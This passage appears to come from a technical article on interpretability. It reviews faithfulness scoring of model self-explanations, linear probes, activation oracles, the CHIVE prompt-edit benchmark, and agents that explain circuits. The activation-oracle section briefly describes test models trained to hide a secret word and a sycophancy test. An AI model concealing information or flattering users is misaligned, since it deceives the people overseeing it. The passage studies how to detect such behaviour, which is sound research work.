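In three of the four models, explanations were faithful more often for correct answers than for wrong ones. For correct answers, Patchscopes found the right "bridge" (the intermediate name, such as Bergman) only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models often took a shortcut from the film to the country. Patchscopes may also have missed some names that were there.

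It could also make the opposite mistake. If an activation represents only the film Persona, the model may describe it as "a film by Ingmar Bergman", carrying out the first hop while writing the description. Bergman's name would then count as evidence of a step the model never took when answering. A probe causes the same problem when it computes the variable itself.

For tasks that classify news articles and legal clauses, NeuroFaith uses an intervention instead. It finds a direction for each concept by difference of means, subtracts increasing amounts of it from the activations, and fits a line to the probability of the model's original answer. The score is the share of concepts in the explanation that matter by this test. The printed formula counts a concept when the line slopes upwards, which would mean that removing the concept made the original answer more likely. The formula presumably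 has the wrong sign.

On correctly classified news articles, the average score was 54.6% for Gemma-2-2B, 96.0% for the 9B model and 74.0% for the 27B model, so larger models were not consistently more faithful. *NeuroFaith*'s ICML 2026 title refers to "mechanistic faithfulness" at the concept level, which describes the classification test better than the two-hop test, because the two-hop test shows only that a name can be decoded.

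### A probe that learns from NeuroFaith's labels

Bhan and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect unfaithful explanations directly. They ran the model on the question, its answer and its explanation together, saved the activation at the last token, and used NeuroFaith's verdicts as labels. They then combined the predictions of difference-of-means probes at each layer after the fifth by vote. The combined predictions had F1 scores of 61.1% to 74.5%, depending on the model and task.

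F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive). If half of the explanations are faithful and "faithful" is the positive class, a probe that always predicts "faithful" has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67%. The reported F1 range is therefore hard to interpret without the class balance. Since the activation comes after the explanation, the probe may also be detecting features of the explanation's wording, such as hedging. A text-only baseline would show whether wording alone can explain the probe's performance.

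The probe learns to predict NeuroFaith's verdict, including its mistakes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 explanations are faithful. NeuroFaith correctly labels 480 of them as faithful, misses the other 120 because Patchscopes fails to produce the name, and wrongly labels 40 of the 400 unfaithful ones as faithful. Its labels are then right 84% of the time. A probe that copied these labels perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, but would be right about faithfulness only 84% of the time. A probe that detected faithfulness perfectly would score 84% on the same test.

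A probe can partly average out random labelling errors, but more data won't help if the errors follow a pattern. For example, if Patchscopes fails mainly on rare names, the probe can learn to classify explanations with rare names as unfaithful. Finding such errors requires a separate set of examples labelled by a different method, such as swapping the intermediate name.

Adding the probe's direction to the activations turned about 9% to 11% of unfaithful explanations into faithful ones, but NeuroFaith also scored these results, so the same errors could affect them. In Gemma-2-27B, the cosine similarity was as high as 0.49 between the directions for the news and legal tasks but as low as −0.37 between those for the legal and two-hop tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction for faithfulness in general.

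### Activation oracles and trained probes

Training a probe requires labels for each new variable. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to avoid this by fine-tuning language models to answer arbitrary questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" If v is the activation from the target model and h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the oracle continues from

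h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can't read a variable that the target model stores only in v's original length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after an activation. They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to hide something. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative in three of four such tests.

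Anthropic's summary of the work describes oracles as probes "on demand", because a researcher only has to write a question. It also warns that oracles may be too expressive. A model might represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle could make that inference itself. An oracle also needs several forward passes to answer a question, while a linear probe needs one dot product.

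In the Persona example, an oracle could recover the word "Persona" from the activation and then recall who directed the film. Researchers call this text inversion. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. The oracle had never seen these facts, so it couldn't answer from memory. It answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Those figures are low, but linear probes had reached only 25% on a related dataset.

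*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. Better training data, activations from more layers and a stronger input signal made the answers more specific. But even after further training on a set of narrow tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. A trained probe is therefore the better choice when a variable has a clear definition and enough labelled examples, while an oracle is more useful for suggesting which variable to define.

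An oracle's yes-or-no answers need a threshold, just as a probe's scores do. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle that nearly always answered "No" was 50% accurate, but the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. For open questions, asking repeatedly helps. In the secret-word game, keeping only answers given by at least eight of ten samples raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. The answers kept can still be wrong, because samples from one oracle can share a mistake.

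### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

If an explanation identifies the cause of a behaviour, it should help someone predict what happens when that cause changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE to test explanations this way, using behaviours that nobody had deliberately put into the model. Four members of the team had also helped develop activation oracles.

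CHIVE collects a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. Another language model picks out unexpected behaviours and edits the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which returned values from `min` to `max + min − 1`. Gemma wrongly treated `max` as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

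CHIVE turns each experiment into a claim with four parts: the behaviour, how often it normally occurs, the edit, and the prediction that the edit will change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. It counts a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leaves out the cases in between.

A predictor then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (a model trained to describe activations in free text) or a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. These were the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

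| Predictor's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two tools clearly hurt Gemini. Allowing more tool calls or showing descriptions of more tokens made no difference for Opus. The tools also didn't help on a second target model.

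The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted no effect more often, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

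In one case, plausible descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The model had copied the name from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

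CHIVE tests explanations of behaviour, not claims about where a model holds a variable, so a description could be right about an activation and still not help with these predictions. The predictors also could not intervene, and some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. In a blog post on the results, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simpler than those companies examine in safety evaluations. They nevertheless recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and stating which conclusions a reader could have drawn from the conversation alone.

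### Agents that explain circuits

An agent that can run interventions has better evidence. Its usual task is to explain a circuit, a set of attention heads and MLP blocks that together produce some behaviour. Scoring the agent by comparing its explanation with a published one can be misleading, because the publication may have been in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuit analyses and found signs that it had memorised at least one.

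The experts' published answers can also be doubtful. One attention head in the language model Pythia-160M was known as a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues propose a score based on whether components with the same description are functionally interchangeable, so it needs no expert answer.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided published answers by using 84 small transformers whose circuits follow known RASP programs. Further training had made the transformers' weights look more natural than those of compiled networks. The researchers left out two versions of a well-known task from the literature because an agent might remember the solution.

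Their agent, HyVE, observes each component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. They score its explanations in three ways:

- The agent assigns each component one of five roles, such as "aggregator", which must match the known role exactly.
- Two language models grade its description of the component as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counts.
- The same two judges decide whether it has correctly described the whole circuit's task, and both must agree that it has.

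Taking the lower grade makes an incorrect explanation less likely to receive credit. The judges agreed well with human raters on a sample of 17 components (kappa of 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.8 for task descriptions).

With four language models, HyVE chose the right role for 67% to 79% of components. Always choosing the most common role would score 44%. Its descriptions of the components scored lower, between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1, so an agent can often find the right role without describing the component correctly.

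A correct task description is weaker evidence, because the agent also sees examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general programming agent. Both described 76.7% of the tasks correctly, although Claude Code ran an intervention on only 15 tasks and did not load the model on four.

HyVE was also tried on ten components that had seemed relevant to adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human raters judged eight of its descriptions correct when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, six with GPT-5.4 and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often mistook decodability for use, concluding that a component caused the answer because the answer could be read from the component's output.

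### When agreement comes from the visible text

A written explanation and a probe can agree because both depend on the same words in the prompt. Suppose half of a set of prompts contain the word "homework". For 90% of those prompts and 10% of the rest, the explanation says that the model took the user for a student. A probe for "student" gives a positive result at the same rates, but within each group its results are independent of the explanations. The two agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.64. Kappa is zero in both groups when calculated separately for prompts with and without "homework".

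Descriptions of activations have the same weakness. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave the describing model the original text instead of the activations, and on some tasks the activations seemed to add nothing. In the CHIVE study, clues in the autoencoder's descriptions predicted an edit's effect with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

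A model explaining itself may also rely on evidence that anyone can see. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. With the same training data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Earlier research on the same two models had found such an advantage in a narrower task, so it remains unclear whether models can draw on information about themselves that others lack.

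Splitting prompts by a cue works only for cues the researcher has thought of. A more general solution is to keep the text fixed and change the model, as the test with fictional people does. For the Persona question, a researcher could teach one copy of the model that an invented director made the film. If an oracle names Bergman for the original and the invented director for the copy, the prompt can't explain the difference. This test isn't enough to check a self-explanation, because the copy would name the invented director whenever asked, whether or not it had used him to find the country. Checking whether it used him still requires a swap while the model is answering.
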